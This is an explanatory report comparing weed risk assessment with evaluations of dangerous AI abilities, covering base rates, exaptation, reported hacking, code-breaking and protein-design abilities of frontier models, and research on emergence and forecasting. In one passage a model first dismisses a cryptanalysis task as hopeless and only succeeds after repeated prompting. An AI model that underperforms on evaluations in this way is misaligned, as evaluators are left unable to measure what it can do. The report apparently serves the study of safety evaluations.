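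The Department of Agriculture's *Form A*, a guide to the system's questions, explains that a potential weed must have had opportunities to show its potential. The assessor can treat a species as a lower risk if people have repeatedly introduced it outside its natural range and it has never established itself there, but not if it simply hasn't been introduced anywhere else. AI evaluators could likewise treat a model's failure at a dangerous task as evidence of lower risk only if the model had repeated opportunities to succeed.

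### Succeeding with traits a species already has

A plant's history abroad can be informative because many invaders succeed with the traits they already have. Ecologists call this ecological fitting, a term that also covers species that begin to use a new food or host without evolving new traits. The ecologist Daniel Janzen developed the idea in the 1980s, partly from his work in Santa Rosa National Park in Costa Rica. Most species there had wide ranges across varied habitats, yet individuals of each species looked much the same everywhere, so they had apparently adapted little to local conditions. Janzen warned biologists not to assume that two species evolved together just because they seem made for each other.

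Charles Darwin found Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, nearly bare in the 1830s. In 1843 the botanist Joseph Hooker recommended planting trees on its highest peak, and ships brought plants from many places over the following decades. By the 1920s the peak was green, and it now supports a working cloud forest. Most of the forest's plants had never lived together before, so they could not have evolved as a community.

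In the simplest cases of ecological fitting, a species keeps doing what it did at home, as when a plant from one dry region grows well in another. An examiner could predict this by comparing climates, and the Australian checklist includes a question about whether a plant grows in places with long dry periods. In other cases, an existing trait takes on a new use, which makes it an exaptation. For example, a plant's defence against one insect may also deter an insect new to the plant. To predict this, an examiner would need to know about the new insect as well as the plant. Similarly, the weakness of the Lake Victoria cichlids depended on the arrival of the Nile perch.

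Ecological fitting helps to explain why the checklist works and where it is likely to fail. A species that invaded Florida with its existing traits carries the same traits to Queensland, so its record is useful there. But no species has such a record before its first invasion. Lonsdale (2010) identifies the hard case as a plant that importers want and nobody knows as a weed. To assess it properly, ecologists would have to understand what makes a species become invasive, and he says they do not yet. Hulme (2012), in *Weed risk assessment*, also finds it unclear how well such assessments work for novel species. The 90% figure may therefore be too high for plants with no invasion record, which are the ones that most resemble an unanticipated AI capability.

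Past records are a less reliable guide to a new AI model than to an introduced plant. The plant that arrives in Queensland is the same species that grew in Florida, whereas a new model differs from its predecessors, sometimes greatly. A record of incidents with earlier models will help an evaluator find the same abilities in the new one, but it can't include an ability that appears for the first time.

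### Why most flagged plants are harmless

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 2% of the plants people want to import would become serious weeds, and that the checklist flags 90% of those and 30% of the harmless ones. These rates match the averages from the country tests, if "flagged" includes harmless plants that the system only holds back for further evaluation. Out of 1,000 plants, 20 are future weeds and the checklist flags 18 of them. It also flags 294 of the 980 harmless plants. The probability that a flagged plant is a serious weed is therefore

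$$\frac{18}{18 + 294} \approx 5.8\%.$$

The system lets in 688 plants, of which two become serious weeds. Its passes are more reliable than its warnings, but largely because serious weeds are rare. A plant chosen at random has a 2% chance of being a serious weed, and a plant that passes has a 0.3% chance.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of imported species that become weeds. *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (Smith, 1999) describes a rule of thumb that about a tenth of imported species get into the wild, a tenth of those establish themselves, and a tenth of those become pests, or 0.1% overall. Each step could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, which would put the overall rate between about 0.01% and 0.8%. Another estimate for Australia is 0.23%. But of 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia as pasture, 13% became weeds.

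| Share of plants that would become weeds | Share of flagged plants that are weeds | Share of accepted plants that are weeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (rule of thumb) | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.23% (estimate for Australia) | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 2% (worked example) | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 13% (pasture plants) | 31% | 2% |
| 50% (a trial with equal numbers) | 75% | 12.5% |

The last row shows how a trial can make alarms look more reliable than they will be in practice. More than three-quarters of the developers' 370 species were weeds of some kind, so a flagged plant in that sample was very likely to be a weed. Smith concludes that, given the base rate, the system is not a reliable predictor and will keep out far more harmless plants than its developers expected.

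Australia may still have good reason to use the system. In the worked example, it rejects about 16 harmless plants for every serious weed, so it is worthwhile if a serious weed does more than 16 times as much damage as a harmless plant does good. This seems likely for many imports. Smith reports that weed control alone was costing Australian farming over $3.3 billion a year, while 96% of the pasture plants had turned out to be useless.

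Further testing can also reduce the false alarms. If a second test had the same accuracy and made its errors independently, it would flag about 16 of the 18 weeds again but only 88 of the 294 harmless plants, raising the share of weeds among plants that failed both tests to about 16%. It would also miss nearly two more weeds. In practice, two tests that rely on the same records will tend to make the same mistakes. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that a second screen for plants Australia's system left undecided cut the share of undecided cases from 27% to 10%.

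An AI evaluator who searches broadly for unlisted abilities faces the same base-rate problem. Most of the odd things a model can do are probably harmless, so even a good search will raise mostly false alarms. The evaluator can repeat and vary tests far more easily than a botanist can grow a suspect plant, but someone still has to decide which alarms to follow up.

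## Which dangerous or surprising AI abilities were repurposed from something else?

Several of the most dangerous abilities in recent AI models look like general skills put to a new use, but in most of the documented cases someone was already testing for the ability. The clearest exception is using mathematics to break codes. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners in April 2026 without publishing any test of that skill, and reported in July that the model had it. It is hard to say whether the other abilities are exaptations, because developers publish little about how they train their models.

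An ability is included below if someone publicly documented it in 2025 or 2026, it bears on security, weapons or privacy, and the developer had not built the model specifically for it. This includes abilities that evaluators expected and found, because a record of only memorable surprises would be misleading. An ability was "listed" if a developer's framework or a published test covered it beforehand.

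The best-known surprise from before those dates came in 2020, when OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-3, trained to predict the next piece of text, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. No developer published a list of dangerous capabilities at the time, so we can't use GPT-3 to judge whether such lists work.

### Did Anthropic train Mythos Preview to hack?

Mythos Preview's hacking skill is an exaptation if Carlini and colleagues are right that it came from general improvements, because training for ordinary work also gave the model the ability to break into software. At least one AI researcher outside Anthropic suspects, without inside information, that the company trained the model directly on cyberattacks. If so, the skill is closer to an adaptation.

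The suspicion that Anthropic trained the model to hack rests partly on how well hacking suits reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. This training works best when a computer can check success automatically. Exploits are hard to write but easy to check, and there is a vast amount of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic could also have turned hacking tests from its safety work into training tasks. The model improved most at hacking, substantially at programming and less in most other areas, as one would expect if the company had aimed at hacking.

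Anthropic's public documents don't settle the matter. The *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It states the goal of the later stages of training, a well-behaved assistant, but doesn't list the tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic did not train the model on any security tasks. That goes further than Carlini and colleagues, who deny only explicit training in hacking. A developer could truthfully deny explicit training in hacking and still have trained a model to find and fix bugs, which takes much of the same skill.

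The benchmark scores are ambiguous too. Anthropic combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one index of general capability. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the trend. Anthropic credits the faster rise to research advances by its own staff, which it won't describe publicly. A broad jump like this is consistent with the hacking ability coming from general gains, but it doesn't rule out extra training in hacking.

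Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) covers only hacking. The research group combined about fifteen security benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

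So the jump was fairly narrow. Targeted training would explain that, but a general improvement might too. An exploit fails if any step fails, so a model that gets a little better at every step may suddenly start completing exploits. The best outside evidence for general gains may be the same model's work on ciphers, since practice at exploiting software bugs would not obviously teach a model to find mathematical flaws.

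The dispute matters for forecasting. If hacking skill comes with general improvement, any developer that builds a model good enough at programming will also give it that skill, intentionally or not. If hacking skill takes targeted training, the developer at least knows which ability to test. The two accounts overlap, because a model has to program well before it can learn anything from practicing hacking.

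Other evaluators already had the ability on their lists, whatever its origin, and Anthropic tested for it even though none of the company's own thresholds covered it. The System Card states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

The existing tests were too easy, though. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all 35 capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic took from a public benchmark. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough to measure what the model could do.

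The list worked better for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found had reached its critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the finding before the broad release and planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

### When mathematics became a security problem

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 61 by 53 is easy, for example, but working out which two primes give 3,233 takes longer. For primes hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer find them from their product in a reasonable time. A better method could break encryption that relies on this difficulty, even if its programmers had made no mistakes.

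Mythos Preview had already found programming errors in encryption software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) reported that the model could also find flaws in the underlying mathematics. One was in HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model found and exploited a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that makes its keys easier to recover. For the smallest version, this reduced the expected computation needed for an attack from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but their keys would have to double in size to be as secure as their designers intended. The person guiding the model had a background in theoretical computer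 science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The model also improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles a message in ten rounds, and the weakened form uses seven. One stage of the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values. The model found a way to make that stage give the same result whichever value was right, so the attacker no longer has to try them. The extra calculation offsets some of the saving, but other shortcuts add to it, and the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall. It would still need $2^{105}$ chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect.

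Anthropic nearly didn't get this result. In the first runs, the model dismissed the task, writing that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need "a good amount of prompting". The model then rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. After a few more such messages and several days of work, it found the new attack. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure caused by under-elicitation. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking that the attack was correct.

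This sequence is close to the best kind of evidence that evaluations miss unanticipated advantages. In April, Anthropic's System Card reported tests of hacking on capture-the-flag puzzles, known software flaws and the Firefox browser. A different chapter reported tests of mathematics, using problems from the US mathematical olympiad, and treated it as a general capability rather than a danger. Capture-the-flag contests often include puzzles with a deliberately weak cipher, but the System Card describes no attempt to find new flaws in ciphers that experts trust. After its partners already had access to the model, Anthropic reported that it could find such flaws.

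One could call this a missing dimension, because research-level code-breaking wasn't on the list. It also resembles a missing combination, because Anthropic had tested both mathematics and hacking but had not published a test that combined them. The miss wasn't dangerous, since HAWK isn't in use and the full version of AES has not been broken. Anthropic had also restricted access to the model, but because of its skill with software, not because anyone had foreseen the work on ciphers.

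On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they place the weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics" and say these do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

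Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the encryption flaws are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices from December 2. In one, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

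No category in the three developers' frameworks explicitly mentions mathematical code-breaking. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both list cybersecurity, which is broad enough to include it. But a tester who reads "cybersecurity" will probably think of software first, and the published tests of Mythos Preview focused on software.

By late July, Anthropic had built CryptanalysisBench with academics, a benchmark of many ciphers for models to attack. Both companies now say they test cryptographic ability before release. The December discoveries would be a success for testing if regular testing led to them, but an early discovery may instead have led to regular testing. Nobody outside the companies can check which happened, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

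### Proteins from a general-purpose model

OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually do this with specialised AI models such as RFdiffusion. A protein that binds tightly to a chosen target can be the starting point for a drug, but the same skill could in principle help someone design a toxin.

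In one example, the task was to design a small protein that would attach to a receptor for an immune signal. The model proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to search for suitable shapes and building blocks. The Japanese news site らぼまる, in *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), quotes OpenAI's interpretation that the models "draw on math, physics, chemistry, and biological knowledge". If that interpretation is right, this is a good example of ordinary abilities working together.

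The laboratory results are more modest than the announcement might suggest. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that a partner company, Onava, made 322 of the small proteins and found that 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. Of the five targets, one accounted for 18 of the successes and another for only one. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the original RFdiffusion paper gave a rate of 19%, although the two experiments may not be directly comparable. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for these designs and chose which candidates to test, so the experiment doesn't show a general model doing the whole job.

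The models did better at redesigning existing proteins. They rewrote the target-binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound the target. On a computer benchmark for designing a protein around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%. GPT-6.2, the model used for the small proteins, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that memorised data may have affected some of the benchmark results.

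OpenAI's models may not have acquired this skill by accident. The company had earlier built a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, which it says it trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function, so it had suitable data and an interest in the subject. It is unclear from the coverage of the GPT-6 result whether OpenAI also trained the general models on any such data.

Evaluators were already testing models on biological design. Anthropic's April System Card included a test of designing biological sequences, on which Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how outside testers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, a set of protein-design workflows in June, before its wide release. A workflow may rely on specialised programs, whereas in November the model did part of the design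 itself. That difference could matter for safety, because controls on specialised design tools would not stop someone who no longer needed those tools.

### Photographs, weapons and influence campaigns

Users discover some of these abilities. Within days of OpenAI releasing its model o3 in April 2025, people posted examples in which it used details such as plants, signs and road markings to work out where photographs had been taken. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason about images step by step, zooming in where needed, and to search the web. Together, these skills could help a tourist work out where an old holiday photo was taken, but they could also help a stalker find someone's home.

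Working out where a photograph was taken was a known risk before users showed how good models had become at it. OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-4V, for this ability in 2023 and described it as a privacy concern. But it was not one of the company's Tracked Categories, which are for more severe harms.

In two less surprising cases, developers' lists of dangerous abilities worked as intended. All three developers list help with biological weapons, an ability that can grow out of ordinary scientific knowledge. Before giving partners access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic had experts probe a version without the usual refusals. They found it strong at combining published research from different fields but weak at work that needed new approaches. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model passed the threshold for known weapons, and applied strong safeguards. It judged that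 the model did not pass the threshold for new kinds of weapon.

The other case is persuasion. Anthropic tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals to run influence campaigns, and it scored in the range of one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company cautions that the test appears saturated and relies on simulation, so the score is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

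### How far the record can be trusted

| Ability and model | Likely source | New use | Listed beforehand? | Who found it, and when | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, Mythos Preview | Programming and reasoning; direct training disputed | Attacking software | Yes, though not as an Anthropic threshold | Anthropic, before release | Right ability, but tests too easy |
| Code-breaking, Mythos Preview | Mathematics and programming | Attacking ciphers | Only under "cybersecurity" | Anthropic, reported after limited release | Missing dimension or combination; under-elicitation at first |
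| Code-breaking, unreleased models | Probably mathematics | Finding weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Benchmark published in July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, before release | None known |
| Protein design, GPT-6 models | Science and programming; use of protein data unknown | Designing proteins that bind to a target | Yes | OpenAI, partly on a pre-release model | None known |
| Locating photographs, o3 | Image reasoning and web search | Finding where someone is | Tested in 2023, but not a Tracked Category | Users, after release | Known risk that ranked low |
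| Help with weapons, Mythos Preview | Scientific knowledge | Combining research relevant to weapons | Yes | Anthropic, before release | None known |
| Influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 | Writing and autonomous work | Manipulating people | Yes | Anthropic, in its own tests | None known; test saturated |

One of the seven cases is a fairly clear miss. The cases aren't a random sample of dangerous abilities, since three concern a single model and six come mainly from the developers' own reports. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from under 1% to about 58%.

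Striking claims also spread before anyone has checked them. Anthropic's System Card reports that in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, the company's staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

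A surprising result can also be due to how hard people looked. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious software flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview arrived. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

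Other biases make misses look rarer than they are. An ability that nobody has discovered can't appear in the table, and the December announcement shows that companies will withhold details of the most dangerous discoveries. An attacker who found a new use for a model would also have good reason to keep it secret. Over-reported surprises have the opposite effect, and we can't tell from the record which effect is larger.

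The evidence is weakest on whether these abilities were repurposed at all. Van Hofwegen and colleagues traced citrate use to an existing gene by testing bacteria that lacked the gene. A developer could do something similar by training a smaller model with and without security tasks and comparing how well the two versions hack. Outsiders can't run that comparison on Mythos Preview, because they have neither its training data nor a list of the tasks that Anthropic rewarded.

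## Where do a model's unplanned abilities come from?

Outsiders can't inspect Mythos Preview, but they can look for reuse inside smaller models whose weights are public. In several of these, training for reasoning drew partly on components the model had already acquired by predicting text. Researchers learned this by examining models after training, and it is much harder to predict which components will be reused.

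### Why predicting text builds other skills

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its weights to reduce its error. Nolfi (2023) explains in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* that this produces unplanned skills because any skill that reduces the error can develop. Suppose a character in a story takes a key from a chest that held nothing else. A model that tracks the chest's contents will assign a low probability to her taking an apple out of it next. Representing what she wants and knows also helps the model predict what she will say.

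Nolfi thought that abilities learned from text would be limited to those humans have, since human minds produced the text. Models might still use those abilities better than people do. He contrasted this with trial-and-error learning, which has no such limit. Developers now add a great deal of trial-and-error learning after pretraining, so by Nolfi's argument the limit need not apply to current models.

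Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare two household products that people found new uses for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and turned it into a toy. WD-40 is a water repellent that many people use as a lubricant, although the company has left the basic formula largely unchanged. Grzankowski and colleagues think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers retrain them to answer questions and give advice. In Gould and Vrba's terms, that is an exaptation followed by adaptation. But an evaluator also has to worry about abilities that resemble WD-40's use as a lubricant, because a model can be useful for a task that nobody retrained it to do.

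### A direction that took on a new role

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for reuse in two open models, the base model Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model derived from it. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. The reasoning model often backtracks, meaning it breaks off partway through a solution, writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach.

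As a network processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. Ward and colleagues first had the reasoning model solve 300 problems, and another model marked where it backtracked. They then ran the same solutions through the base model and recorded its activations at the tenth of its 32 layers, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Subtracting the overall average from the average at these points gave a direction:

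$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{a}_{\text{overall}}.$$

A second direction, extracted from the reasoning model in the same way, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the first. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated.

Next, they added each direction to each model's activations as it wrote. The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack more, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction did. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. Five other changes to the activations affected the reasoning model much less, though random noise did have some effect. The base model's direction did not work simply by making the word "wait" more likely.

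This resembles exaptation because the direction existed before fine-tuning and came to trigger a behaviour that it did not trigger in the base model. Nobody knows what it did in the base model. Ward and colleagues suspect that it represents something more abstract, which the two models use differently. The change may also be smaller than it looks, because the base model was processing text in which a change of mind was about to come. The direction may already have helped it predict changes of mind like those it triggers in the fine-tuned model.

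A tester who had only the base model would have learned little from this direction, because strengthening it there had no visible effect on backtracking. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models and found only one component of the mechanism. Backtracking sometimes occurred when the direction was inactive, and the direction was often active without backtracking.

### Old parts or new ones?

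In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) examined nine pairs of models, including the pair that Ward and colleagues had studied. Two researchers worked on both papers. Four of the nine reasoning models had learned by reinforcement learning, four by imitating a stronger model, and one by both methods.

The team sorted the sentences that each reasoning model wrote into 5 to 15 kinds, and trained a direction in the base model to bring out each kind. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which direction to add to the base model. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model probably already had the necessary mechanisms and lacked only the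 ability to use them at the right time.

On a test of school mathematics, for example, the largest base model got 69.5% of problems right, its reinforcement-trained version got 97.2%, and the hybrid got 95.5%, closing 94% of the gap. Across three mathematics tests, hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement, but about 11% for the five trained at least partly by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the 11% figure could instead reflect a weakness in their method.

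In the pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied, the hybrid scored 44.0% on the school problems, slightly below the base model's 45.6%, while the reasoning model scored 94.3%. The direction they found may therefore be a part of the base model that the reasoning model reuses in a largely new mechanism. Exaptations in animals are often similar. Feathered arms, for example, also needed new muscles and bones before animals could fly with them.

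Other researchers approach the question by counting how often a model succeeds in many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 60%, the model seems to have gained an ability when it has only become more reliable. The engineering report *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such a case. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

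The evidence is mixed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can assemble chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model, by improving the separate steps. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes that both sides are right, but about models that start with different abilities. If the base model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can do every step but almost never completes the whole, training may teach it to combine the steps. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that could do every step reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. After a modest amount of instruction in combining the steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

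Qu's proposal gives evaluators something to measure before the final stages of training, but measuring it takes many attempts. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who runs 100 has only about a 1% chance of seeing it succeed. A developer who trains the model on that task may run far more attempts and will reward every success.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers call an ability "emergent" if it appears abruptly as models grow, but also if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. An ability can have either property without the other, and the long dispute about emergence is mostly about abruptness.

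*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that were absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and used about eight times as much computation, later did better than chance.

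Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.5 scores about $0.5^5 = 3\%$. At 0.8 it scores 33%, and at 0.95 it scores 77%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden jump on whole answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps disappeared.

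Partial credit can give a warning that an all-or-nothing score would hide. But an exploit either works or doesn't, so the people defending the network still face a real jump. Partial credit also only helps with abilities that someone has thought to score.

Scoring explains some jumps but not all of them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. Among the other 28, some showed sudden breakthroughs, some showed larger models doing worse, and some had results too noisy to show a trend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from the literature that better scoring can reduce this irregularity but not eliminate it.

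Part of the remaining abruptness comes from chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point, but they fell into two groups, those that could handle longer sums than they had trained on and those that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they would see a jump when that model happened to be in the successful group. The two groups remained distinct on a continuous score. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in language models that they had partly reset and retrained, but those had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and chance may matter less in the largest models.

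Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a network when an ability appears. They used Pythia, an open family of small models whose developers saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights) during each training run. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the ability appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs. By then, the network had learned which earlier tokens to draw on, known as an attention pattern. When the researchers copied 16 of the new patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, most of the ability appeared. The earlier network already had nearly everything it needed, much as Lenski's bacteria had a citrate transporter but no way to switch it on in oxygen.

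### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning

If a model already has most of the parts, a little training might reveal an ability before it appears unaided. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They measured a model's general progress by its pretraining loss $L$, which is its average error at predicting text. On a given task, they assumed that performance stays flat until the loss falls below some level $E$ and then rises in a straight line:

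$$\text{performance} = A \max(E - L, 0) + B.$$

Here $B$ is the score from guessing and $A$ is the rate of improvement. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raises $E$, so a weaker model, which has a higher loss, can begin to succeed. More examples raise it further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a weak model on different numbers of examples $D$ and fitted the curve

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

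Researchers can extend the curve back to the few examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on four benchmarks, using models with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed. All four predictions were close. They then checked how early the method would have worked. On two of the benchmarks, it forecast well from models trained with about a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared (3.9 and 4.3 times less). On the other two, it needed models trained with about half (1.9 and 2.3 times less).

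Anthropic's 2023 policy schedules a test at every fourfold increase in scale. On that schedule, a forecast with a fourfold lead would nearly always come in time. If the ability were equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, measured in doublings of scale, a 1.9-fold lead would give warning about 46% of the time and a 2.3-fold lead about 60%.

Snell and colleagues also predicted that the Llama 2 family would begin to solve a hard programming benchmark at around 325 billion parameters. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion, so nobody could check. The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already there or speeds up the learning of a new one. They warn that their fine-tuning method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

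The later work on chance suggests that such forecasts are less certain than a single series of models makes them look, because another run might acquire the ability earlier or later. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, addresses this by forecasting each run separately. In 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points, one attention pattern reliably formed before the ability to continue repeated sequences. Its timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired the ability, typically about 15% of training in advance. Howe has shown this only in small models. Neither this method nor Snell and colleagues' can forecast an ability that nobody has thought of, because Howe's needs a named ability with a known internal precursor and Snell and colleagues' needs a set of examples of the task.

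### How training differs from natural selection

Natural selection changes a population, because variants that leave more offspring become more common. Training usually changes a single network, by calculating which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The mathematics is closer than this suggests. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites a standard equation from evolutionary biology,

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\,\nabla \ln \bar{W},$$

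in which the average trait $\bar{z}$ moves in the direction that most increases the logarithm of average fitness $\bar{W}$, adjusted for the heritable variation $G$. Training similarly moves the weights in the direction that most reduces error. Both processes preserve what helps with the current objective, and neither checks what else it might be good for.

A developer writes down a model's training objective and can keep a record of every training task, whereas biologists have to infer past selection from fossils and living species. This makes unplanned abilities easier for developers to forecast, though not for outsiders. But pretraining rewards anything that helps predict any kind of text, from chemistry papers to court transcripts, while a lineage of lizards adapts to a much narrower set of demands. Models therefore probably acquire many more skills that could have a second use, which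 makes forecasting harder.

Training is also far faster than evolution, even the evolution in Lenski's flasks. Researchers can therefore train hundreds of small models and see how often an ability appears, as Zhao and colleagues did. But developers also release new models within months of one another, which leaves evaluators less time to study each model before the next one is released.

Developers can return to earlier versions of a model and experiment on them, which biologists can rarely do with an organism's ancestors. If a model has 154 checkpoints, developers need at most eight tests to find when an ability first appeared, because each test halves the range. Researchers can also copy an attention pattern from a later checkpoint into an earlier one to see what changes. Lenski can revive frozen ancestors of his bacteria, but each replay takes weeks or longer, and biologists cannot revive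 feathered dinosaurs at all. However, Baherwani and colleagues had to choose a task before they could search for when a model learned it, and retraining one of the largest models hundreds of times would cost too much.

Of the differences between AI and biological evolution, the one that makes unexpected abilities most likely to emerge is that AI models have users. People start looking for new uses of a model on the day it comes out, whereas no one was looking for new uses of a dinosaur's feathers, and flight could evolve only when small steps towards it happened to benefit the animals. Users also share the prompts and scaffolds that work, as they did when o3 turned out to be good at identifying where photographs were taken. An attacker can copy a published scaffold within minutes and has no reason to report what it made possible. Developers can pay people to look for new uses before release,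 but a small team with a few weeks can't try everything that millions of users will.

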